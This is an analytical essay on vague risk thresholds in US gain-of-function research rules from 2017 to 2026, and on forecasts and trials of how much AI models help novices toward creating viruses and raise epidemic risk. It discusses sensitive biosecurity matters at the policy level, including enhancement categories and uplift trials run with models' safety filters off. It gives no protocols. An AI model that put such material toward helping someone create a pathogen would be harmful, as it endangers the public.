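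The trigger stated several probabilities in words, which makes their combined effect hard to see. Suppose "likely" and "reasonably anticipated" both mean a chance of at least 60%. A virus with a 60% chance of spreading widely and a 60% chance of causing severe disease would meet the definition, although its chance of doing both is only 36% if the two are independent. If the project has a 60% chance of producing that virus, the chance of it producing one that does both is about 22%. A reader who takes both phrases to mean 90% would get about 73%.

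The review group judged each project by eight criteria. Among other things, the science had to be sound, the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely, and there could be no safer method that was equally effective. The benefits to society also had to justify the risks. This requirement is the break-even test in words, without values for the benefit, the loss or the probability. If a project failed any criterion, the group had to recommend against funding it, but HHS left the final decision to the funding agency.

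### Three reviews in nearly five years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the group had reviewed only three proposals by September 2022, all on influenza. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and HHS approved both in 2018. The group found the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen.

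The group saw only the projects that agencies sent it, so the small number, three, could mean either that such research was rare or that agencies were failing to refer it. NIH had identified 21 projects with experiments covered by the 2014 pause, but the pause was broader than the 2017 trigger, so many of those projects may not have needed a referral.

GAO mainly criticized HHS for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that it could mean more likely than not, while others might take it to mean certain. An agency would refer a project with a 70% chance of creating a pandemic pathogen for review under the first reading but not the second. A project with a 20% chance would not reach review under either.

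HHS and the CDC accepted that the phrase was open to interpretation, but NIH told GAO that the criteria were well defined. Yet NIAID, the NIH institute that funds most of this research, had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. This probably made the system safer, but it also meant that one institute's internal instructions set the threshold used in practice.

Published decisions often clarify vague legal phrases, but HHS did not disclose who sat on the review group or how it applied the criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. Such threats are a good reason to withhold names, but a weaker reason to keep the group's reasoning secret. GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and still listed the recommendation as open in March 2025.

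### The 2024 definition

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged three earlier policies and sorted research into two categories. Category 1 covered work with listed microbes and toxins that could yield knowledge or products that somebody might misuse. Category 2 covered work that could produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Both categories used the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which the policy defined to mean that relevant experts would generally expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". The definition did not require high confidence, but it excluded outcomes that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

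This was an improvement, because an agency could no longer wait until a dangerous result was more likely than not. But it left a wide range of probabilities that could count as either "non-trivial" or "highly unlikely". An expert could use either term for a 1% chance, depending on whether they are thinking about how often experiments work or how bad this result would be.

The definition also assumed that experts generally agree, and the policy had no rule for combining their views when they don't. If seven out of ten virologists think an outcome highly unlikely and the other three put its probability at 20%, an agency could follow the majority and exclude the project from the policy, or decide that the three higher estimates make the likelihood non-trivial.

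The policy used the same words for outcomes of very different severity. A 1% chance of a slightly hardier crop disease may be acceptable when a 1% chance of a pandemic virus is not. Reviewers could read "non-trivial" more strictly for worse outcomes, but the policy didn't require this, and each reviewer would have to decide how much stricter to be.

### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He accused the previous administration of too little oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology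 Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

The order defined dangerous research as work that would seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, and that could have significant consequences for society. It did not say how likely the outcome had to be. An official can tell from a proposal what a researcher seeks, but nobody knows what an experiment will achieve until it is over. A project with another aim that might produce a dangerous virus by accident was therefore hard to classify in advance.

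Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, point out that an experiment unrelated to virulence can accidentally produce a more virulent strain, and that the researchers won't notice unless they measure its virulence.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the government announced it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven outcomes with small changes:

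- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

HHS had used nearly the same list in 2017, but only to mark projects that deserved "extra care" from the review group. Under the new policy, the list helps determine what the government may fund, and it applies to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or materials, not only to likely pandemic pathogens. HHS had also exempted immunity research with a clinical or agricultural justification. The new list drops that exemption, although according to a footnote, readers should weigh the potential benefit of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and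 drugs, against the potential harm.

The policy divides research into two main groups. Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or "has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. They may fund work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes, with the same proviso about consequences, once an independent body has reviewed it. (Separate rules restrict research abroad.)

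| Text | Trigger | Meaning of the probability phrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | "Reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Undefined | Departmental review |
| 2024 policy | "Reasonably anticipated" to lead to a listed outcome and a significant threat | "Non-trivial likelihood" | Institutional and federal review |
| 2025 order | Seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes | No such phrase for the outcome | End of federal funding |
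| 2026 policy, banned research | Seeks, achieves or "has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes | Undefined | No federal funding |
| 2026 policy, reviewable research | "Could potentially result" in one of them | Defined only for a similar phrase | Independent review |

The drafters closed the gap that the order had left for accidental results by adding "substantial risk", but they did not define the phrase. They kept the 2024 definition word for word and attached it to "has/have the potential", so it presumably also applies to "could potentially result". If so, a substantial risk must be greater than a non-trivial one. This ranks the two groups, as the Asilomar levels ranked experiments, but does not show where either begins.

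Intention can matter more than probability under these rules. A team that deliberately tries to make a virus more transmissible falls under the ban even if its chance of success is only 1%, as long as the consequences could be serious. Another team with a 5% chance of producing the same result as a side effect might pass the review. Treating the two teams differently makes sense as a way to discourage that kind of research, but the risk doesn't justify it, because the virus would be equally dangerous in both cases.

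### From the investigator to the review body

The principal investigator, the scientist leading the project, is the first to decide whether it meets either definition, and she must attest to her answer in writing before applying for federal money. If she thinks the project may meet one, she carries out an initial risk-benefit analysis with her institution's review committee, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official at the institution then certifies the application.

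The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering to find projects that the scientists have misclassified. For a potentially dangerous project that it may want to fund, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure the team will do no banned research, and safeguards such as limits on laboratory access.

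The agency sends these documents to a single review body for the whole government, whose members are to include experts in microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, this body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent cases. Its main task is to make sure the project falls outside the ban. The agency then makes the funding decision. If it approves the project, the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year. If the research may have crossed into the banned category, the team must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

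The rules don't give the investigator, her committee or the review body a figure for "substantial", and nobody has to record the probability behind a classification. The investigator could take the word to mean 30%, her committee 5% and the review body 1%, and the documents would not show the difference. The review body must write its own criteria, and agencies must define their review standards, so either could still supply a number.

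The threshold for consequences to society is equally vague. The policy gives examples of harm that is severe enough, such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or trade losses affecting an important farm commodity. These examples help, but research meets this threshold if it "could" cause such harm, which, read literally, includes a one-in-a-billion chance. A reviewer who finds that absurd has to choose her own cut-off.

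### One proposal, two reviewers

A hypothetical team wants to know whether a livestock virus could adapt to people, so that veterinary agencies can decide which outbreaks to watch. It plans to study how changes in the virus affect its ability to infect cells from different species. Two reviewers read the proposal, and both estimate a 5% chance that an altered virus will infect human cells better than the original does.

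One reviewer thinks a 1 in 20 chance is substantial when the resulting virus might start an epidemic, so she places the project under the ban. Her colleague notes that the experiment will probably not produce such a virus and that in ordinary speech a substantial risk is more than 5%, so he classifies the project as potentially dangerous and sends it for review. Both readings of the policy are reasonable. A third reader could call 5% highly unlikely and conclude that the project needs no special review.

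The reviewers could also disagree for reasons other than the 5%. If the team hopes to find changes that let the virus infect human cells, it arguably "seeks" to alter the range of hosts, and the ban would apply whatever the odds. If the team only wants to measure the effects, perhaps it isn't seeking that. The reviewers might also differ over whether the project could harm society, because a virus that infects human cells in a dish can't necessarily spread between people.

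The team might avoid the problem by redesigning the experiment. Warmbrod and colleagues mention viral particles that can't fully reproduce, which would let researchers study some questions about infection much more safely, though other questions require the whole virus. With such a particle, even the cautious reviewer might agree that the risk was not substantial. The researchers in the third project reviewed under the 2017 framework changed their methods in a similar way.

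### What "substantial" would have to mean

The government could settle the reviewers' disagreement by defining a substantial risk as, say, 5% or more. Whether 5% is the right figure depends on how likely the altered virus would be to escape and how many people it would then kill. Let q be the probability that the project creates such a virus, and D the expected number of deaths from a year's work with it. If the research is expected to save B lives, the highest acceptable value of q is

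q* = B/D

Suppose B is 100 lives and the virus is as dangerous as those in the influenza dispute. The estimates from that dispute then give very different values:

| Source of the estimate | Expected deaths in a year (D) | Highest acceptable chance of creating the virus (q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, recalculated, highest | 1.9 million | 1 in 19,000 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, recalculated, lowest | 1,700 | 1 in 17, or about 6% |
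| Fouchier's highest probability, with the worst death toll | 0.05 | No limit |

On Fouchier's figures, the team would pass the test even if it were certain to create the virus. On the highest of the critics' figures, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating it would mean 1,900 expected deaths, yet many reviewers would call that chance highly unlikely and let the project go ahead without special review. A fixed definition would help by making classification more consistent, but officials would still have to choose between the old estimates to know whether the definition was safe.

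### Too strict and too lax

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office for public health emergencies, describes the policy as replacing several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) stressed that it was the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and that some projects would now face independent assessment.

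A single policy is easier to follow than several overlapping ones, and a list of known microbes would miss a dangerous new one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain projects because no list can cover everything biologists may do. But the new policy is no clearer about probability. "Substantial risk" is as open to interpretation as "reasonably anticipated" was in 2017, and the wording matters more now because it can trigger a ban instead of a review.

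Many microbiologists fear that the policy will stop too much research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks. Others quoted there doubt that existing safeguards had a gap that required another committee. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, by the biosecurity organisation NTI, had already called some of the order's measures promising but said that the order also threatens research needed for pandemic preparedness.

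These fears have some basis, because the list sets no minimum size for a change. Even a small increase in a microbe's stability counts as a listed outcome, and only the condition about consequences for society keeps ordinary work out. Gronvall and her co-authors had warned in 2021 that a broad definition burdens useful research while a narrow one lets dangerous research through. They noted that nearly all work on microbial evolution is technically gain-of-function research, and that even routine diagnostic work can change a virus. But a definition limited to deliberate genetic engineering would have missed one of the two 2012 ferret experiments, because Kawaoka's team used random mutations.

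The 2026 policy could block an experiment whose result is fairly likely but only modestly dangerous, while allowing one whose result is unlikely but far more dangerous. Lipsitch has long argued for weighing the number of possible deaths as well as the probability. By that test, an unlikely pandemic virus may deserve more scrutiny than a likely but minor change to a crop disease. Reviewers can take severity into account in this way, but the policy contains no instruction to do so.

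Penalties may push scientists towards caution. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that institutions may face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists declare no concern. Yet a scientist who reports a doubtful project risks having it banned. Some will report almost everything, others will drop the work, and a few may persuade themselves that the risk is trivial. Because the threshold is vague, these choices depend largely on how each scientist feels about the penalties.

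### Projects still on hold

Scientists whose work NIH had already flagged cannot yet find out how officials will interpret the phrase. NIH issued notices about the order in May and June 2025 and paused projects it identified as potentially dangerous. Those projects are still paused under the new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps them on hold until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. The projects can then go through the new process, which may end in approval or a ban.

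The policy's timetable is confusing because it sets two deadlines for guidance. The opening section gives departments 180 days to issue guidance suited to their own work, while a later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) and NIH both cite the shorter period. Counting from 20 July, the 120 days end on 17 November 2026 and the 180 days on 16 January 2027. The review body is due by 18 October 2026.

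As of early October 2026, none of these dates has passed, and no agency appears to have published its guidance. If agencies publish it on 17 November and a review takes the full 90 days, a project paused in June 2025 will have waited about 20 months for a decision. The government will in effect have refused the project for that time without anyone having to decide whether its risk was substantial.

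## Forecasts of AI capability and of AI-assisted epidemics

The officials who wrote the US pathogen rules described the probability of harm in words. Researchers who study AI have more often asked experts for numerical forecasts of when AI models will match trained biologists, how much a model will help a beginner in a laboratory, and how likely an epidemic is as a result. Events since 2025 have tested some of the forecasts about models and beginners, but nobody has been able to test the forecasts about epidemics, which are the ones a risk-based rule would need.

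### The risk of an epidemic in 2028

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked how much large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might raise the risk of an epidemic. The study was a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. The 68 participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

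Each participant estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then made new estimates for 13 scenarios in which LLMs had gained some capability by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers, which the superforecasters' resembled:

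| Assumption | Annual risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Suppose a biologist expected models to match virologists in the 2030s and is asked to assume they will do so by early 2026. She would infer that AI is advancing much faster than she thought, and may raise her estimate for that reason alone. The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore not a measure of the danger of that one capability.

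The experts' median estimate of the risk was slightly lower for an AI that lets half of all non-experts make a live virus than for one that does well on a test, even though the first is far more alarming. The difference is small and medians of 46 answers are imprecise, but it suggests that the experts had no settled view of how an AI's test score relates to the risk of an epidemic.

Experts thought the safeguards would cancel about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. A regulator can use that estimate without agreeing on the baseline, because it concerns the share of the added risk that the safeguards would remove. The estimate is still an opinion about measures that nobody had tried in a world with such models.

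### A milestone more than five years early

Most participants expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared the virologists' test scores with those of OpenAI's o3 and found that the model could match a top-performing group by April 2025. The institute thinks that LLMs have probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

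This is a large error on a question with a clear answer. The experts knew the subject of the test and the superforecasters had good records elsewhere, but most people in both groups were wrong by more than five years. Their estimates of epidemic risk in the no-assumption case were therefore also based on a mistaken view of what models could do.

Based on its own answers, the panel should then have raised its median from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But when the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters after April 2025, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were different, and some of the later forecasters may have expected safeguards to work or may not have known about the test result. Even so, a regulator who had planned to act when the condition was met, because of the 1.5% forecast, would have found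 that forecasters no longer gave that estimate.

### The trial with 153 beginners

A model that answers virologists' questions well may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised controlled trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They work with Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

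The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without LLMs, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

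The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial had too few successes to show whether LLMs helped. The ratio between the two success rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs may have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

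Other measures in the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55% of the others. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs raise success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses more of the data.

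The participants' behaviour may explain why the effect was small. The models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because videos show the hand movements. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

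The trial omitted some obstacles that a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. But it may understate how much AI can help now, because the models date from mid-2025, newer ones are more capable, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

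### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the predictions with the outcome:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
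| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast was nearly twice the observed success rate for the internet group and five times the observed rate for the LLM group. The LLM group's four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so chance cannot explain the gap between this result and the forecast of 27%.

Superforecasters' predictions came closest to both success rates, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then those of the virologists, who knew the work best. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the order held in more than three-quarters of the institute's resampling tests. The virologists may have done worst because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

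The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged on how much LLMs help relative to the internet alone. Dividing one median by the other gives a factor of 2 for the superforecasters and 1.3 for the virologists, which is closer to the 1.4 from the pooled analysis. The virologists may have been badly wrong about beginners but roughly right about how much LLMs help. If a regulator used this trial to pick superforecasters as the better group, that decision would depend on which measure was used.

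*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, lists three sources for estimates of this kind: subject experts, expert forecasters, and LLMs that simulate experts. It rates subject experts as the most valid source, but scarce. The Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt that ranking. The paper also acknowledges that calibration against real outcomes is unresolved, and that because groups of human experts disagree, there is no firm standard for judging the simulated ones.

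Forecasters therefore expected slower progress on the virology test than occurred, and overestimated the effect of AI in the laboratory trial. Adjusting all their forecasts in the same direction would have improved one and worsened the other. The first error was about how fast models gain knowledge, and the second was about how much of that knowledge beginners can use in laboratory work. Even within the trial, beginners did much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected and much worse at the later tasks.

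After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of an LLM group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, exactly five people would have to succeed for the rate to fall in that range. That is surprisingly close agreement to base on one small trial, especially since the forecasters had just been wrong by a factor of five.

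### A 200-fold gap in the risk estimates

The same 77 people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower.

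A gap this wide can determine whether a safeguard seems worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would halve the annual risk of a $1 trillion loss. It is worth having if that risk is above 0.02% without the measure. Someone at the lower quartile would expect it to avert $25 million of loss a year and would reject it, while someone at the upper quartile would expect it to avert $5 billion a year and would accept it.

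The forecasters who best predicted what students would do in the laboratory trial still disagreed widely about how likely an epidemic is. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 most accurate, ten of them superforecasters. Their median estimate was 0.18%, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%, which differ by a factor of more than 70.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small given that they had overestimated the LLM group's success fivefold, but it is reasonable if they thought most of the risk came from accidents or trained scientists, because a trial with beginners provides little evidence about either.

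The range of estimates also became much narrower. The institute suggests that the trial and the other forecasters' answers together increased consensus. Respondents saw both at once, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from the evidence rather than from people moving towards the middle of the group. Agreement reached by moving towards the middle makes a regulator's decision easier but no more likely to be right.

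The forecasters also said how a stronger result would change their estimates. If 25% of the LLM group succeeded in a new trial, against 5% of the others, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of the LLM group succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would only roughly double the estimate, because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

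### Catastrophe by panel average

A larger panel gave far higher probabilities to a wider set of harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts judged how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

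The panel put the probability at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are now. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. Assuming practical safeguards, the panel's estimates were still above 10% for five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24.

Taken literally, the answers imply an implausibly high overall risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. An AI-assisted biological weapon could fall under two of them, so a regulator who simply combined the percentages would count the same disaster more than once.

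The figures are also averages, so they don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this describes the uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of its members' opinions. The average would be 21.5% whether every member said 21.5% or about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest thought it impossible.

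Part of the disagreement may come from the definition. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, so experts who pictured different harms were answering different questions. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. A law triggered at 10% would therefore depend on that wording. The study is better suited to ranking risks, which is its stated purpose.

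### From a test result to an annual risk

Developers test what their models can do, while a risk threshold needs the probability of harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to get from one to the other. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. (He was also an author of the 2025 forecasting study and the Active Site trial, so the three are not independent.) He considers only attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. His model has six factors:

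annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money and a given level of education. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. O is the share of those who would also succeed outside such ideal conditions, without anyone stopping them. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

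Righetti compares today's baseline with a scenario in which trials show that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus, and also helps them plan an attack. The table gives the values in his final 2025 report, which came after the draft his reviewers saw. An arrow marks a change from the baseline to the AI scenario, and the last row is the product of the four factors above it.

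| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year (R), per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

(Righetti's tables describe O as the share of attackers who are caught or stopped, and one of them prints 33% instead of 26%. His totals work only if O is the chance of success and the lower figure is right.)

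The last row sums to about 0.008 attacks a year at the baseline and 0.057 in the AI scenario. Righetti puts E at about 20%, which makes the annual probability of an epidemic about 0.16% at the baseline and 1.1% in the AI scenario. His own figures, from simulations that vary all the factors at once, are 0.15% and 1.05%.

The evidence is much better for some factors than for others. Statistics on degrees and wealth support A. Centuries of natural epidemics give a basis for D, which Righetti sets at 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. L is a judgement, but trials can test it. It depends partly on persistence, and Righetti assumes that only about 8% of people who put in a month's work on such a project would keep going for a year.

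E is harder to estimate. He multiplies a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic today by a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. That comes to 16%, which he rounds up. When participants in the 2025 study estimated the chance that any suitable design exists, many answered near zero and many near certainty, so a figure in the middle represents neither group.

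There are almost no past cases from which to estimate R. Righetti looked at past attacks and consulted experts, who disagreed. The median superforecaster among his reviewers gave a hundredfold range for science graduates, from 0.01 to 1 per million. The factors are multiplied together, so making R ten times higher for every group would raise the baseline to 1.6%, and making it ten times lower would reduce the baseline to 0.016%.

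Much of the sevenfold increase in the AI scenario also comes from assumptions that no laboratory trial could check. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% increases the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti assumes that the same AI would double the PhDs' success rate and raise everyone else's tenfold, which brings the annual probability to 0.69%. He also assumes that twice as many graduates and others would try once they knew they had a better chance, which brings it to 1.1%. He leaves O unchanged, even though the scenario includes help with planning, because he expects the newly capable people to be less able on average, which would cancel out the effect of that help.

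The Active Site result changes this model's estimate only slightly. If LLMs raise laboratory success 1.4-fold for everyone except the PhDs, the annual probability rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. At 2.62-fold, the top of the trial's range, it rises to 0.23%. The trial shows that mid-2025 models were probably far from Righetti's scenario. But the baseline estimate of 0.16% has a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, and trials of laboratory skill cannot narrow the part of that range that comes from uncertainty about R.

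Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year at the baseline and 14,000 in the AI scenario, and values the difference at about $100 billion. These figures are the medians of his simulations, but a break-even calculation needs the means. If the results are roughly lognormal, with the ranges he reports, the means are about four times as high, or 8,000 and nearly 60,000 deaths a year. A regulator who took the published figures as expected harm would require safeguards that are too weak.

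Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% at the baseline to 0.6% in the AI scenario. These medians are close to Righetti's results, but they are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers first. Some of their individual ranges also did not overlap. Their uncertainty grew at each stage, from about tenfold for the number of people to a hundredfold for the probability of an epidemic and a thousandfold for the deaths.

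The two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute can also be compared with Righetti's model, in which an extra 10% of graduates succeeding adds about 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk. The 77 forecasters added only 0.4 points for a 20-point gain in the success rate, although their question covered every kind of human-caused outbreak. The answers need not match, because Righetti's scenario includes help with planning and counts a lower death toll as an epidemic. But they show how much people who accept the same test can still disagree about what its results imply for risk.

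### Are such numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance of a still rarer event, human extinction caused by AI. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability estimate must be justified like any other claim.

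They see only three ways to justify a probability. The first is to point to similar past events, as a car insurer does. Extinction by AI has no precedent, and comparisons with the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of an advanced AI. The second way is to use a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physicists can extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for technology and politics.

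The remaining forecasts rest on personal judgement and vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 3%, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Although the organisers paid participants for persuading others, few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record is not a reason to trust one forecaster over another on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times its true probability. Because such events rarely come up, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another.

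This part of their argument applies fully to epidemics. By the rule of three, confirming an annual risk of 0.3% takes about 1,000 years without a large outbreak. If none occurs in 2028, the forecasters who said 0.005% and those who said 1% will both appear to have been right. The Active Site forecasts don't help, because they mainly concerned successes that occurred about 5% and 7% of the time, far more often than large epidemics do. The most accurate forecasters of those results still gave estimates of epidemic risk that differed by a factor of 70.

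Their objection about past events is weaker here, because natural epidemics are a fair guide to how many people an artificial one might kill, and trials can measure how much AI helps a beginner. The objection still applies to estimates of how many people would try to cause an epidemic and whether their virus would spread. Since the factors are multiplied together, uncertainty about those two is enough to make the product unreliable. Righetti's clear model does not solve this problem, because the uncertainty in its inputs carries over to the result.

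Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that estimates might converge because forecasters anchor on published numbers. The narrower range in the institute's second survey fits both that prediction and the institute's more favourable explanation.

They are more hopeful about forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because these can be checked, which makes a forecaster's track record informative. The forecasts for the virology test and the trial could indeed be checked, and both were badly wrong. They also warn that a test score may be a poor guide to practical use, and the gap between o3's score and the beginners' results supports this warning.

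The law professor Matthew Tokson replied in the online magazine Lawfare with *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He objects that many existing laws would be ruled out if the state could never limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. This is surely right, and the history of recombinant DNA supports it. The Asilomar organisers had no probabilities, and few people would now say they should have waited for some.

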